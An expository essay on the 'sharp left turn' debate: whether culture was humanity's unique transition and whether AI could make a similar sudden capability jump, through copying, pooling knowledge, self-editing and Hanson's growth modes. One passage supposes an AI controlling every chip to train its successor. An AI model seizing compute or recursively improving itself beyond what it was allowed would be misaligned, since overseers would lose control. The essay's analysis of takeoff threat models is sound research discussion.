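Children absorb culture far better than young chimpanzees do, but Kulveit warns that this advantage may be a result of the transition rather than its cause. Once culture existed, evolution had about ten thousand generations to favour children who were good at learning from it. Similarly, the large difference between wolves and chihuahuas today doesn't show that the chihuahua's ancestors had a latent capacity for harmlessness. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* cites Kulveit's point that researchers still don't agree on which innovation mattered most, and mentions symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures as candidates.

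Kulveit suggests that the main event was the start of cultural evolution, which he describes as a search that ran on many brains at once, outlived all of them, and discovered things such as fire and trade. Cultural evolution might have started with something very small. He imagines a world in which repeating a specific 128-bit string casts a spell that makes an ape 50% fitter. The apes have more than enough capacity to pass on 128 bits, but nothing happens until one of them stumbles on the right string.

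Cannell thought that Kulveit was focusing on details and missing the main point. He said that without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can transmit much general knowledge about the world, so they are irrelevant to the takeoff. Kulveit replied that this proved his point, because symbolic language is a new code, and a new code can make a sudden difference without any increase in capacity. For example, adding a modem to an old telephone line lets the same wire carry far more data.

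Kulveit seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Everyone in it agrees that culture made humans different, but Pope's conclusion about AI depends on how it did so. Pope may be right that AI developers have nothing similar ahead of them if the amount of transmitted knowledge gradually passed a break-even point, but if humans discovered a better code for transmitting knowledge, AI systems might discover one too. Kulveit mentions Eric Drexler's proposal that AI models could share knowledge much more efficiently in a format of their own than in human language.

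### Whether AI training has similar gains left

Pope describes two ways in which AI could still improve rapidly. AI systems could do AI research, so that each generation helps to build the next. They could also seek out their own training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results much faster than human scientists can. He expects each to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

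The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) doubts this, arguing in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that both routes closely resemble the cultural mechanism Pope describes. An AI system that works out how to train other AI systems is like a person working out how to teach other people. One that collects new training data is like a parent preparing lessons for a child. Mowshowitz asks why the same kind of process shouldn't have a similar effect again, especially if AI researchers as good as people could run at machine speed in many copies. He adds that the periods of human history have been getting shorter, from millennia of agriculture to centuries of industry and decades of information technology. A takeoff lasting a few years would fit that pattern.

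In a reply, Pope said that AI research has little in common with the cultural mechanism and that collecting new data has a moderate amount in common with it. He argued that the human case was special because culture suddenly released about nine orders of magnitude of learning that had been going to waste. Mowshowitz said he didn't understand why the nine orders of magnitude mattered. By Pope's own estimate, only about five reached the next generation, because culture passes on only one part in 10,000. A much smaller jump could still be dramatic. If AI made research a thousand times faster, a year would bring as much progress as a thousand years do now.

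They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Suppose you are wondering whether powerful learning systems have a general tendency to jump. When you learn that humans jumped, you should multiply your odds by

P(humans jump, if the tendency exists) / P(humans jump, if it does not)

Pope thinks both probabilities are close to 1, because the special features of evolution were enough to guarantee a jump. The ratio is then about 1, so the human case provides no evidence about the tendency. Mowshowitz argues that if human capabilities had instead risen steadily over millions of years, people would surely have worried less about sudden jumps in AI, so the jump that did happen should make them worry more. This is correct in principle, but the effect may be tiny. If humans had a 90% chance of jumping even without the tendency, the ratio can't exceed about 1.1. Pope's argument works if he is right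 about what caused the human jump, which Kulveit disputes.

Kulveit also doubts that AI has little waste left to remove. Whatever GPT-4 learned in context was gone in the next conversation, whereas a person would have remembered it. Pope's argument covers the computation that developers use for training, but not what a model works out while people are using it, which is lost much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. This loss is probably the best candidate for an AI equivalent of the waste that culture removed. Nobody knows how large the loss is, because millions of conversations may teach a model the same few things, just as a thousand children all learn to walk.

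Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, instead criticises Pope for discussing only one of the three things he says cultural progress requires. Pope discusses how people produce and share ideas, but they also have to select the good ones and keep building on those. Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data, because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Their judgement also improves with practice. Pope's second route to a takeoff suggests that new data would be the main limit on such progress, but Byrnes points out that some scientists have always learned far more than others from the same number of measurements.

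The retention model also leaves out selection. It counts everything people pass on as knowledge, but a group with perfect retention and no judgement would preserve all its mistakes.

In January 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AI models could not yet select ideas in a way that accumulated. Scientists who discover an error can remove it from the next edition of a textbook, and their students learn from the corrected version. A model could notice an error during a conversation, but its weights stayed the same. Byrnes allowed that unreleased models might already be overcoming this limitation. If AI systems have inherited only part of what makes human culture work, their capability may jump when they acquire the rest. Cannell could accept this and still hold that the transition happens only once, because the jump would give AI systems something that humans already have.

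### Fire, writing and science

People used fire and stone tools long before they began to farm. Farming, and later the Industrial Revolution, accelerated progress again with hardly any change in the human brain. One of Cannell's readers asked why only the first of these changes should count as a transition.

Cannell replied that language, writing, printing, telecommunications and computers are all stages of the same transition. Early language was crude and carried little information, but it improved steadily. Each later technology let people store more knowledge outside their brains and share it more widely. He accepts that the transition was gradual, but thinks it had only one direction and is now well advanced.

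Another reader argued that mathematical ideas and the methods of science also make people more intelligent in a broad sense. A defender of Cannell answered that these were possible only because people could already accumulate culture. He called culture a meta-ability of the whole population and suspected that there might be no other meta-abilities to gain. The critic saw no real distinction, because a larger skull or a good mathematical idea also helps people acquire many further abilities.

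Cannell insisted that culture differs enormously from a larger brain, because a larger brain has the same billion seconds of experience to learn from, while culture makes the amount of data grow with the population and with time. The critic replied that the billion seconds may not be a firm limit, since mathematicians can generate unlimited material in their own heads. The critic added that Cannell had given no reason why other changes couldn't make such a difference too.

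The retention model partly supports Cannell. Writing raises r, science raises f and farming raises N, and none of these changes the form of the equation. But farming also lets knowledge support a larger population, which makes N depend on K and so changes the equation's form. The claim that there was only one transition therefore depends a lot on the choice of equation.

The fact that science depended on culture is weak support for the view that culture was the only transition. Culture depended on brains, and brains depended on animal life, yet nobody concludes from this that animal life was the only transition.

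Copying is harder to reconcile with Cannell's view. A commenter noted that people pass on only what fits into words, so much skill and intuition is lost whenever a scientist, engineer or artist dies. An AI system can be copied with everything it has learned. Cannell agreed that this is a major advantage, but he thinks people have already written down much of their most important knowledge. In the retention model, though, f was only 0.001. If copying raised it to 0.1, each generation would add a hundred times as much knowledge under the same equation. So even if humans have already gone through the only transition, AI could still make knowledge grow much faster.

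Cannell thought hardware was the main limit on that speed. He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which could together perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He thought training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. At the upper end, an AI system that controlled every chip would need more than a week to train a successor one level above human ability. At the lower end, it might get three levels above human ability in a week. Cannell expected the limit to loosen as chips improved.

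## The view that there is no general ability, only many specialised ones

Ruthenis and Cannell both think that humans gained something general, whether it belongs to the individual brain or to culture. Other writers deny this and see a person as a collection of particular abilities, just broad enough to seem general to the person who has them.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain how people learn wholly new fields, such as computer programming. Millions of people have learned to program, although programming hardly existed before the 1940s and did not help their ancestors survive. The first programmers had nobody to teach them.

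### Blind spots and chess

Goldfeder and colleagues include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for many years at Meta. They think people call humans general because an educated adult can do many different things and because humans can specialise in almost any trade, from plumbing to medicine. They consider both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then cite humans as the best example of it.

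They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the other way round. They infer that some tasks, even very complicated ones, feel easy because human survival depended on them. Tasks that never mattered for survival feel hard, and people may not even notice the ones they can't do at all.

Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but he would lose to an ordinary chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans are bad at it. LeCun says this is because the brain has too little memory and is too slow to search through many possible sequences of moves.

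Carlsen's defeats show only how well a human can play chess, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns, so this example is less convincing than it looks. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, taught itself chess in less than a day, much faster than any person, but it played millions of games against itself to do so. Carlsen became a grandmaster after a tiny fraction of that number, so humans need more time to learn but far less experience.

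After Yann LeCun dismissed general intelligence on a podcast, Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing it with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because, like a universal computer, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, so he found it more remarkable that humans invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

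Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly equivalent to a universal computer, which they doubt, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides may be right, because Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while his opponents describe what it can learn with the resources it has. But his point about inventing chess doesn't depend on unlimited resources, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't really answer it.

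### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a 1997 theorem by Wolpert and Macready, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem.

Suppose mushrooms differ in only two ways. The cap is red or brown, and the mushroom grows on wood or in soil, which makes four kinds. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label all four. You know that both red kinds are poisonous and that the brown kind on wood is edible. Is the brown kind in soil safe to eat?

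Only two of the sixteen labellings fit what you know. The fourth kind is edible in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right in exactly one of them. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of labels for the first three kinds, so every learner is right about the fourth kind in eight of the sixteen labellings. Averaged over all the labellings, a learner that reasons carefully is right half the time, and so is one that always guesses the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

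The standard reply is that real problems aren't an even sample of all possible ones. If at most one feature ever matters, only six labellings can occur: all four kinds are poisonous, none are, or the poisonous ones are just the red, the brown, the wood-growing or the soil-growing kinds. Imagine a learner that looks for such a rule and guesses "edible" if none fits.

| Labellings | Number | Right about the fourth kind |
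|---|---|---|
| At most one feature matters | 6 | 6 |
| All others | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 8 |

The learner still scores one half overall, as the theorem requires, but it is right every time in the six cases that occur.

Real problems have patterns. Similar things tend to behave in similar ways, and a few causes often explain many effects. A learner that assumes only this might do well at chemistry, surgery and programming, even though it would do badly in a world without patterns. The theorem shows that human learning must rest on some assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether those assumptions are about life on the savannah or about any world that has regularities. Hassabis accepts that every finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, which is consistent with his position because those kinds may be very broad.

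The same reply applies to the claim that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. With 100 yes-or-no features instead of two, there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Storing an arbitrary labelling of them would take one bit per case, far more than all the world's computers can hold. Nearly all these labellings have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise it case by case. Neither humans nor anything else can do this, and the result would be of little use.

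Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is true if every task needs its own share, but a system can learn a skill such as reading once and then use it in thousands of tasks. A learner can also wait to see which tasks come up instead of preparing for every possible one in advance.

### Fast adaptation as the goal

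Goldfeder and colleagues would accept that last point, because they consider learning very important. They want AI researchers to pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would judge progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by an ever-growing list of tests.

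The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* describes a similar view of LeCun's, that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without having trained for it, and that stored knowledge and practised skills don't count. So although LeCun and his co-authors reject generality, they consider meta-ability the most important thing a mind can have.

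Goldfeder and colleagues still expect the best systems to be specialists. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for the same parts of the model, a problem known as negative transfer. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each input to a small group of specialised components. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became so good partly because its developers designed it for that task alone. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore think that predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

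But a system with specialised parts can still be general as a whole. A university is divided into specialised departments, yet it can teach nearly every subject. A system that could learn every useful task would be general in the ordinary sense, whatever was inside it. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this objection and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a field. They think the belief that humans are general has led researchers to aim at copying humans, which is too modest a goal. That may be a good reason to change the goal, but it doesn't show that humans lack a broad ability to learn.

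They say that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. To explain programming, they would have to put it inside that range, along with calculus, tax law and everything else that people have learned since. The claim would then be hard to refute, because any field would count as inside the range as soon as somebody learned it. The claim would be more informative if they could name a learnable and useful field in advance and predict that people would fail at it. Their example of echolocation doesn't quite meet this standard, because some blind people have learned to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than bats.

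### A mind made of modules

Some evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, argue that the mind consists mostly of modules, each of which evolved to solve one problem that human ancestors faced repeatedly. A module works quickly and unconsciously, and uses only its own store of information. There may be one for recognising faces and another for detecting people who cheat in an exchange.

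Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, report two arguments for this theory before they criticise it. One is that natural selection can produce a complex mechanism only if the same conditions recur over many generations, so no mechanism can have evolved to solve a problem that came up only once.

The other argument is that an all-purpose learner would have no way to tell which of the countless things it could do at any moment matter. Specialised modules have this information built in. For example, they make people look at moving objects before still ones, and at faces more than feet. Cosmides and Tooby say that general mechanisms "achieve generality only at the price of broad ineptitude".

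Chiappe and MacDonald accept that modules are the best solution to stable problems, such as finding one's way in three-dimensional space, and that a mind with only general mechanisms couldn't have evolved. But they think a general problem-solver can use its motives to determine what matters. A hungry child doesn't consider every possible action, because hunger makes food the goal and the child knows it has reached that goal when it eats. Evolution had to supply the hunger but not a method for satisfying it, because the child can cry for a parent, copy someone who has found food, stumble on something edible or work out a plan.

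In reply to the argument from recurrence, Chiappe and MacDonald say that human ancestors lived through rapid and irregular change. Over the past million years, parts of Europe alternated between dense forest and cold, dry grassland, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. Selection could favour an ability to handle new problems as long as new problems of some kind kept arising, even if no particular one recurred. They add that the largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest swings in climate. This fits their theory, but it also fits the theory that larger brains helped people to learn from one another.

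They find a similar ability in other animals. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, and some ravens worked out how to get it, though others never did. The successful ravens pulled up a length of string with the beak, held it down with a foot, and repeated this until they reached the meat. Each movement was probably innate, but the sequence was new. Heinrich thought these ravens had planned it in their heads, because they managed it soon after first seeing the string, without gradual trial and error.

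Programming is especially hard for the modular theory to explain, because a module responds to the kind of input it evolved for and our ancestors never encountered code. Defenders of the theory could plausibly say that programmers use ancient modules for language, planning and tracking objects, but something would still have to combine these modules for a purpose none of them evolved to serve. Chiappe and MacDonald think working memory does this by letting people hold information from several modules in mind and combine it deliberately. If they are right, the mind has at least one general part as well as many specialised ones.

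### Thousands of small insights

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that powerful abilities, including those of humans, come mainly from a large amount of accumulated knowledge, and that the design of the mind that holds it matters less. He therefore doubts that a few insights into intelligence would let one AI system overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his online debate with Yudkowsky from late 2008.

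His main example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals, most of whom had never seen a mouse. Few people have understood so early what an important technology would look like, but the team never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

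Hanson thinks most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as key ideas, and that these improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore doesn't think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he thinks even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart little. He explains farming in a similar way, saying that people could settle in one place once they had learned enough about managing plants and animals to live off the land around them.

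Yudkowsky answered that economists have only ever studied economies run by human brains, so we can't use their models to predict what would happen if the brains themselves improved. He asked whether the last fifty years of history would have kept the same timetable if researchers' minds had run on the latest computer chips throughout. Hanson replied that people should prefer theories that have worked in familiar cases, since it is far too easy to invent new ones for unfamiliar cases.

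A contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later judged that Hanson had been right about content, because the AI systems then causing excitement relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly didn't produce new knowledge. Programs that learned games by playing against themselves were an exception. The claim about new knowledge has become less accurate since language models began to solve some of Erdős's problems, but those models had also been trained on an enormous amount of human-written mathematics.

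Hanson can easily explain how most of today's programmers acquired their skill, since they learned from textbooks, colleagues and other people's code. The first programmers are harder for him to explain. They started with plenty of content, including mathematical logic and electrical engineering, but someone still had to combine it into a new skill. If ability comes mostly from content, it should matter little who receives it, so Hanson would also need to explain why a chimpanzee can't learn from a textbook. He could answer that understanding a textbook requires a lot of earlier content, but then he would have to explain how human children acquire that content.

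### Breadth without a common cause

People who can do many things might have one underlying ability that helps with all of them, or they might simply be able to do many things. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers who evaluate AI don't need the underlying ability. They define the generality of a model M as its average performance:

generality of M = average of f(t) over tasks t from Q

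Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a distribution that determines how often each task comes up. The formula has no term for intelligence. In support, they compare language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and LMArena, which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. The models that did best on one were often not the best on the other.

People who hold this view accept that abilities often go together, but they think overlap between tasks can explain this. Badminton and handball both require quick feet, for example, so players who are good at one may be good at the other even if there is no general athletic talent. This example does not settle whether overlap or a common factor better fits the statistics.

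An average can hide important differences, since one model may fail only at the hardest tasks and another at easy ones scattered everywhere. Dhar and colleagues therefore also look at how success changes with difficulty. If ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success, they calculate the spread S from

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and use 1/S as a second measure of generality. A high value should mean that a model succeeds at nearly everything up to some level and then fails. Three invented systems show that this works only sometimes:

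| System | Tasks it solves | 1/S |
|---|---|---|
| A | All tasks up to difficulty 1 | 3.5 |
| B | Half of the tasks at each difficulty up to 2 | 1.7 |
| C | All tasks up to difficulty 2 | 1.2 |

The measure sensibly ranks A above B, which solves just as much overall but less predictably. But it ranks C last, even though C can do everything A and B can. So 1/S is useful only for comparing systems that are about equally capable.

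Dhar and colleagues also claim that when a model is tested on n tasks with m examples each, the error in estimating its generality shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But their derivation includes a separate error of about 1/√n, which comes from sampling only some of the possible tasks, and more examples per task can't reduce it.

The larger difficulty is that an average measures what a system can do but doesn't explain how it came to do it. In 1930, Q would not have included programming. Dhar and colleagues can add it later, and the score will then show that many people are good at it, but not why they could learn it so soon after it appeared. They would have to explain this by saying that programming overlaps with older tasks. But if every new field overlaps with what people already do, that overlap begins to look a lot like a general ability.

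### Minds that do not fit on one line

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a different argument, about whether systems can be ranked by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to divide them into types or weight the types. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally reasonable formula would give a very different result.

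Suppose one system scores 0.9 at proving theorems and 0.2 at navigating a city, while another scores 0.5 at both. If the two tasks count equally, the first system wins by 0.55 to 0.5. If navigation counts three times as much as proving theorems, the second wins by 0.5 to 0.375, even though neither system has changed.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that humans succeed in only a few environments. Almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or in the middle of the sky. People also can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A dolphin that judged humans by how well they did in its own surroundings would be as unfair as a person who expected a self-driving car to play chess.

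This seems right about rankings, but many comparisons are still possible. A system that did better than another in every environment would rank higher however the environments were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. They can therefore accept that humans learn an unusually wide range of things, including programming. They deny only that there is a sharp break between narrow and general minds. A transition doesn't require a single ranking either, since a change in how a species acquires abilities could be real even if nobody could say how much more intelligent the species had become.

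Some researchers go further and reject comparisons between different kinds of mind altogether. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this position pluralism and illustrates it with desert ants. These ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works very well on featureless ground, but navigating by landmarks would work much better in a forest. A pluralist concludes that each method is best in its own place and neither is more intelligent.

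Oldenburg and colleagues point out that pluralism may make the word "intelligence" useless, because every species that has survived must have methods that work where it lives. Pluralists also need to explain why one species can learn so many different methods. People can learn to navigate by landmarks, by counting their steps or by the stars, and they can write a program that navigates for them.

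## The view that further transitions lie beyond the human one

Humans became far more capable than other animals in a short stretch of evolutionary time, and some writers see no reason why this should happen only once. In the symmetry argument, they claim that a new kind of mind might surpass humans in the same way that humans surpassed other species, and that anyone who denies this should be able to explain how the two cases differ.

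A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* used a symmetry argument against Cannell's claim that brains are already efficient. Cannell holds that knowledge is either lost or kept, but the reader argued that this would break the symmetry only if keeping knowledge were all-or-nothing, and humans keep only a small part of theirs. Another commenter argued that humans are probably about as stupid as a species can be and still build a civilisation. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species barely able to accumulate knowledge would have transformed the world before evolution could improve that ability much further.

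This is a good reason to think that capability could rise far above the human level, but such a rise doesn't imply another transition. A child who has just learned to read will get much faster at it without gaining another ability comparable to reading. The symmetry argument shows that a second transition wouldn't be strange. To show that one is likely, defenders of this view have to name a change that would do for AI what culture did for humans.

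### Other ways to find abilities faster

Cannell's critics named several possible further transitions besides mathematical ideas. A larger working memory would let someone follow several trains of thought at once and connect them, and so solve problems too big for any one person to hold in mind. A mind might also inspect and reprogram itself, or copy a piece of its own code, change it, and test which version works better. On this view, culture is one of many changes that help a mind or a society find new abilities faster.

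Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, agreed with Cannell that there can't be endless levels of learning, but he expected one or two more. One would come from adding capacity to a brain that has nearly filled up and is learning less and less from experience. The other would come from changing the brain's long-distance wiring, for example by using half of the visual cortex for mathematics. He thought either change could turn someone of below-average intelligence into a skilled mathematician, and someone already skilled into the greatest mathematician in history.

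Nobody has tried this, so it is only a guess. Cannell thinks human variation is evidence against it. About a hundred billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as John von Neumann or Einstein, which suggests to him that human ability levels off. But all those people had brains of roughly the same size and layout, so they provide little evidence about a brain with a different layout.

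A defender of Cannell replied that all these advances, like science, happen inside the cultural regime, and that advanced AI would speed up the growth of culture without replacing it. The defender admitted that which changes to call special is partly a matter of taste. The practical question is whether a later change could still be large and sudden enough to have the effects people fear from AI.

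The reply works well for mathematical ideas, which spread from person to person like the rest of culture, but less well for rewiring the brain. If someone alone on an island had a visual cortex that began to do mathematics, they would gain abilities that nobody had passed on to them. Culture might have made the surgery possible, but the gain itself would come from a different mechanism.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

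In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could greatly exceed humans. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do work that other animals can't.

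Speed alone would not be a transition, because it would not change how knowledge grows with thinking. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes Bostrom's estimate that a copy of a human brain running ten thousand times faster could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a society of such minds doubled its knowledge with every 20 years of thinking, it would do so every seventeen and a half hours, but each doubling would still require the same amount of thinking. The real gain would be smaller than this calculation suggests, because experiments on slow things such as trees or patients would take as long as before.

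A collective superintelligence can improve by adding members or by organising them better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* names corporations as the nearest existing example, though Bostrom means something much more powerful. One of Cannell's readers suspected that better organisation could achieve a lot. Societies of millions haven't existed for long, few have existed at the same time, and all have had to work with selfish people, so humans have probably tried only a small part of what is possible. Adding members changes the rate of growth, while a new way of combining them could be a transition, as culture was.

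Quality superintelligence fits the definition of a transition best because it involves a new ability, but that ability would also have to change how capability grows. A mind that could picture ten-dimensional shapes, for example, could do something no human can but might still learn everything else at the ordinary pace.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, adds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A society of very fast but otherwise ordinary minds might design a mind of higher quality, so an increase in speed alone could lead to a transition even if it is not itself a transition.

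### Copying a trained mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the largest advantages of advanced AI to come from AI workers being digital, and argues that people who imagine such AI think too much about how clever each system will be. Google could run a million copies of its best engineer, with skills and judgement intact, and a firm could copy a whole team that had worked well together. Because the firm would train the original once and spread the cost over all the copies, it could afford to give the original far more education than any person gets.

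Copying changes what limits the number of skilled minds. A hypothetical community of 1,000 researchers starts with ten lifetimes of stored knowledge, forgets nothing, and adds a thousandth of its members' experience to the stock. If the community stays the same size, the stock grows by one lifetime per generation and reaches 110 lifetimes after a hundred generations. If the community grows in proportion to its knowledge, the stock grows by 10% per generation and reaches about 138,000 lifetimes over the same period.

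Farming societies used extra food to support more people, but rich societies mostly don't use extra wealth to have more children. A firm that spent its profits on more copies would restore the link between knowledge and population size. Copying therefore changes the growth equation of a rich society today back to that of a farming society, but with a much shorter generation.

More minds might not produce proportionally more knowledge. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of important advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blamed a shortage of attention, since scientists can't read most of what their colleagues publish.

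Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One physicist gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable result required stacking several flawless layers and wiring them without a short circuit. The physicist also doubted that science would progress as fast as it does now if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, and this seems right. Lists of great advances tend to include a few from each period, however many there were, so they probably understate what the extra scientists achieved.

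Copying may also become less exact. Cannell notes that the most efficient hardware might store what it learns in analogue components, whose state is hard to read out precisely. A commenter replied that engineers could train a second machine to imitate the first, and Cannell largely agreed. He also noted that because training is so expensive, there would be many copies of only a few minds, which might all miss the same things.

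### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel's boldest proposal is that copies could merge what they learn. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs everything they learn. The copies might report in words, exchange the numerical patterns that represent ideas inside a model, or have their lessons written directly into the weights of the central model. Patel calls this a step change because people can't transfer knowledge directly from one brain to another and have to spend years teaching it.

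Those years get longer as knowledge grows. Patel mentions that top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it takes them longer to reach the frontier. Suppose that adults have 40 working years, that it takes K years to learn what is already known, and that each generation extends the frontier by a tenth of the time left over:

K(next) = K + 0.1 × (40 − K)

Starting from 20 years of study, the frontier reaches 33 after ten generations and never gets past 40, because people would then spend their whole careers catching up. If each new mind could receive the existing knowledge at once, the equation would become

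K(next) = K + 4

which has no upper limit. Pooling would therefore change the form of the equation. People already avoid the limit to some extent by specialising, but then nobody knows enough to connect distant fields, which a pooled mind might do easily.

This argument's weakness is its assumption that pooling works. Patel says there would be almost no miscommunication, but his only working example is Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. That software learns one skill, and the drivers aren't trying to combine conflicting theories. He also suggests that AI systems might keep exchanging short messages, because compressing an idea can turn information into insight. Patel gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

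### Editing the learner

People can improve their study habits, but they can't rewrite the procedure by which their brains learn, which only evolution has done. An AI system that could edit its own learning algorithm would use what it knows to learn faster. In the equation Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ + g, the gain g would then depend on K instead of being constant. Of all the proposed mechanisms, this one is the strongest candidate for a transition, because it is new and it changes the equation.

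Growth still might not be explosive, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last. One of Cannell's readers expected each of the first few rounds of improvement to take a few months and less than double the system's ability, but also expected a total gain of about a hundredfold in six to twelve months. A hundredfold gain takes at least seven rounds of that size, so the later ones would have to be much shorter. The reader expected software improvements to run out after a gain of ten to a thousand times, when further progress would have to wait for new hardware.

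A larger working memory would have a smaller effect. It would raise g, perhaps by a lot, and make some problems solvable for the first time, but g would then stay at its new level. Pen and paper already partly extend working memory. The equation would change only if a system could keep enlarging its memory as it learned, which would already be a form of self-editing.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history offers some evidence about whether large accelerations come in a series. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled world economic output over the past two million years. Until recently most people lived close to subsistence, so he could use population as a rough guide to output. He found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fit the data well, and that each was far faster than the one before.

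Hanson tried two models. The first simply adds four exponential terms together. The second has three terms, x, y and so on, and combines each new one with what came before by the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

At a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch from the old mode to the new one more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's estimates are 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which worked alongside farming. In a revision of May 2000, the doubling times are as follows:

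| Mode | Four terms, added | Three terms, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the three-term model, which Hanson prefers, growth was 246 times faster under farming than under foraging, and is 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If a new mode were faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, it would become nearly seven million times larger in a year. Hanson describes a case in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040. He expects such growth to run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

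Each mode is exponential, so they all follow the same equation with different rates. A change of mechanism might make them separate regimes. Hanson suggests that farming societies spread seeds and tools from neighbour to neighbour, whereas industrial ones spread knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. If he is right, the new way of growing existed inside the old economy long before it affected total output. That weakens the reply that every later advance happens inside the cultural regime, because a new regime would probably have to start inside the old one.

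### How much two jumps can show

Three growth modes give only two jumps in speed. If Hanson is right that the next jump will come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, each of the three jumps is equally likely to be the middle one in size, so the next jump has a one in three chance of falling between the first two. He can add a third earlier jump by counting the growth of animal brains, which doubled in maximum size about every 34 million years, as an earlier mode. That raises the chance of the next jump falling within the range of earlier ones to one in two, but it means comparing growth in brain size with growth in economic output.

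The forecast also depends on how one counts the modes. In the four-term model, the same reasoning gives a next doubling time of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an early announcement of the work. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

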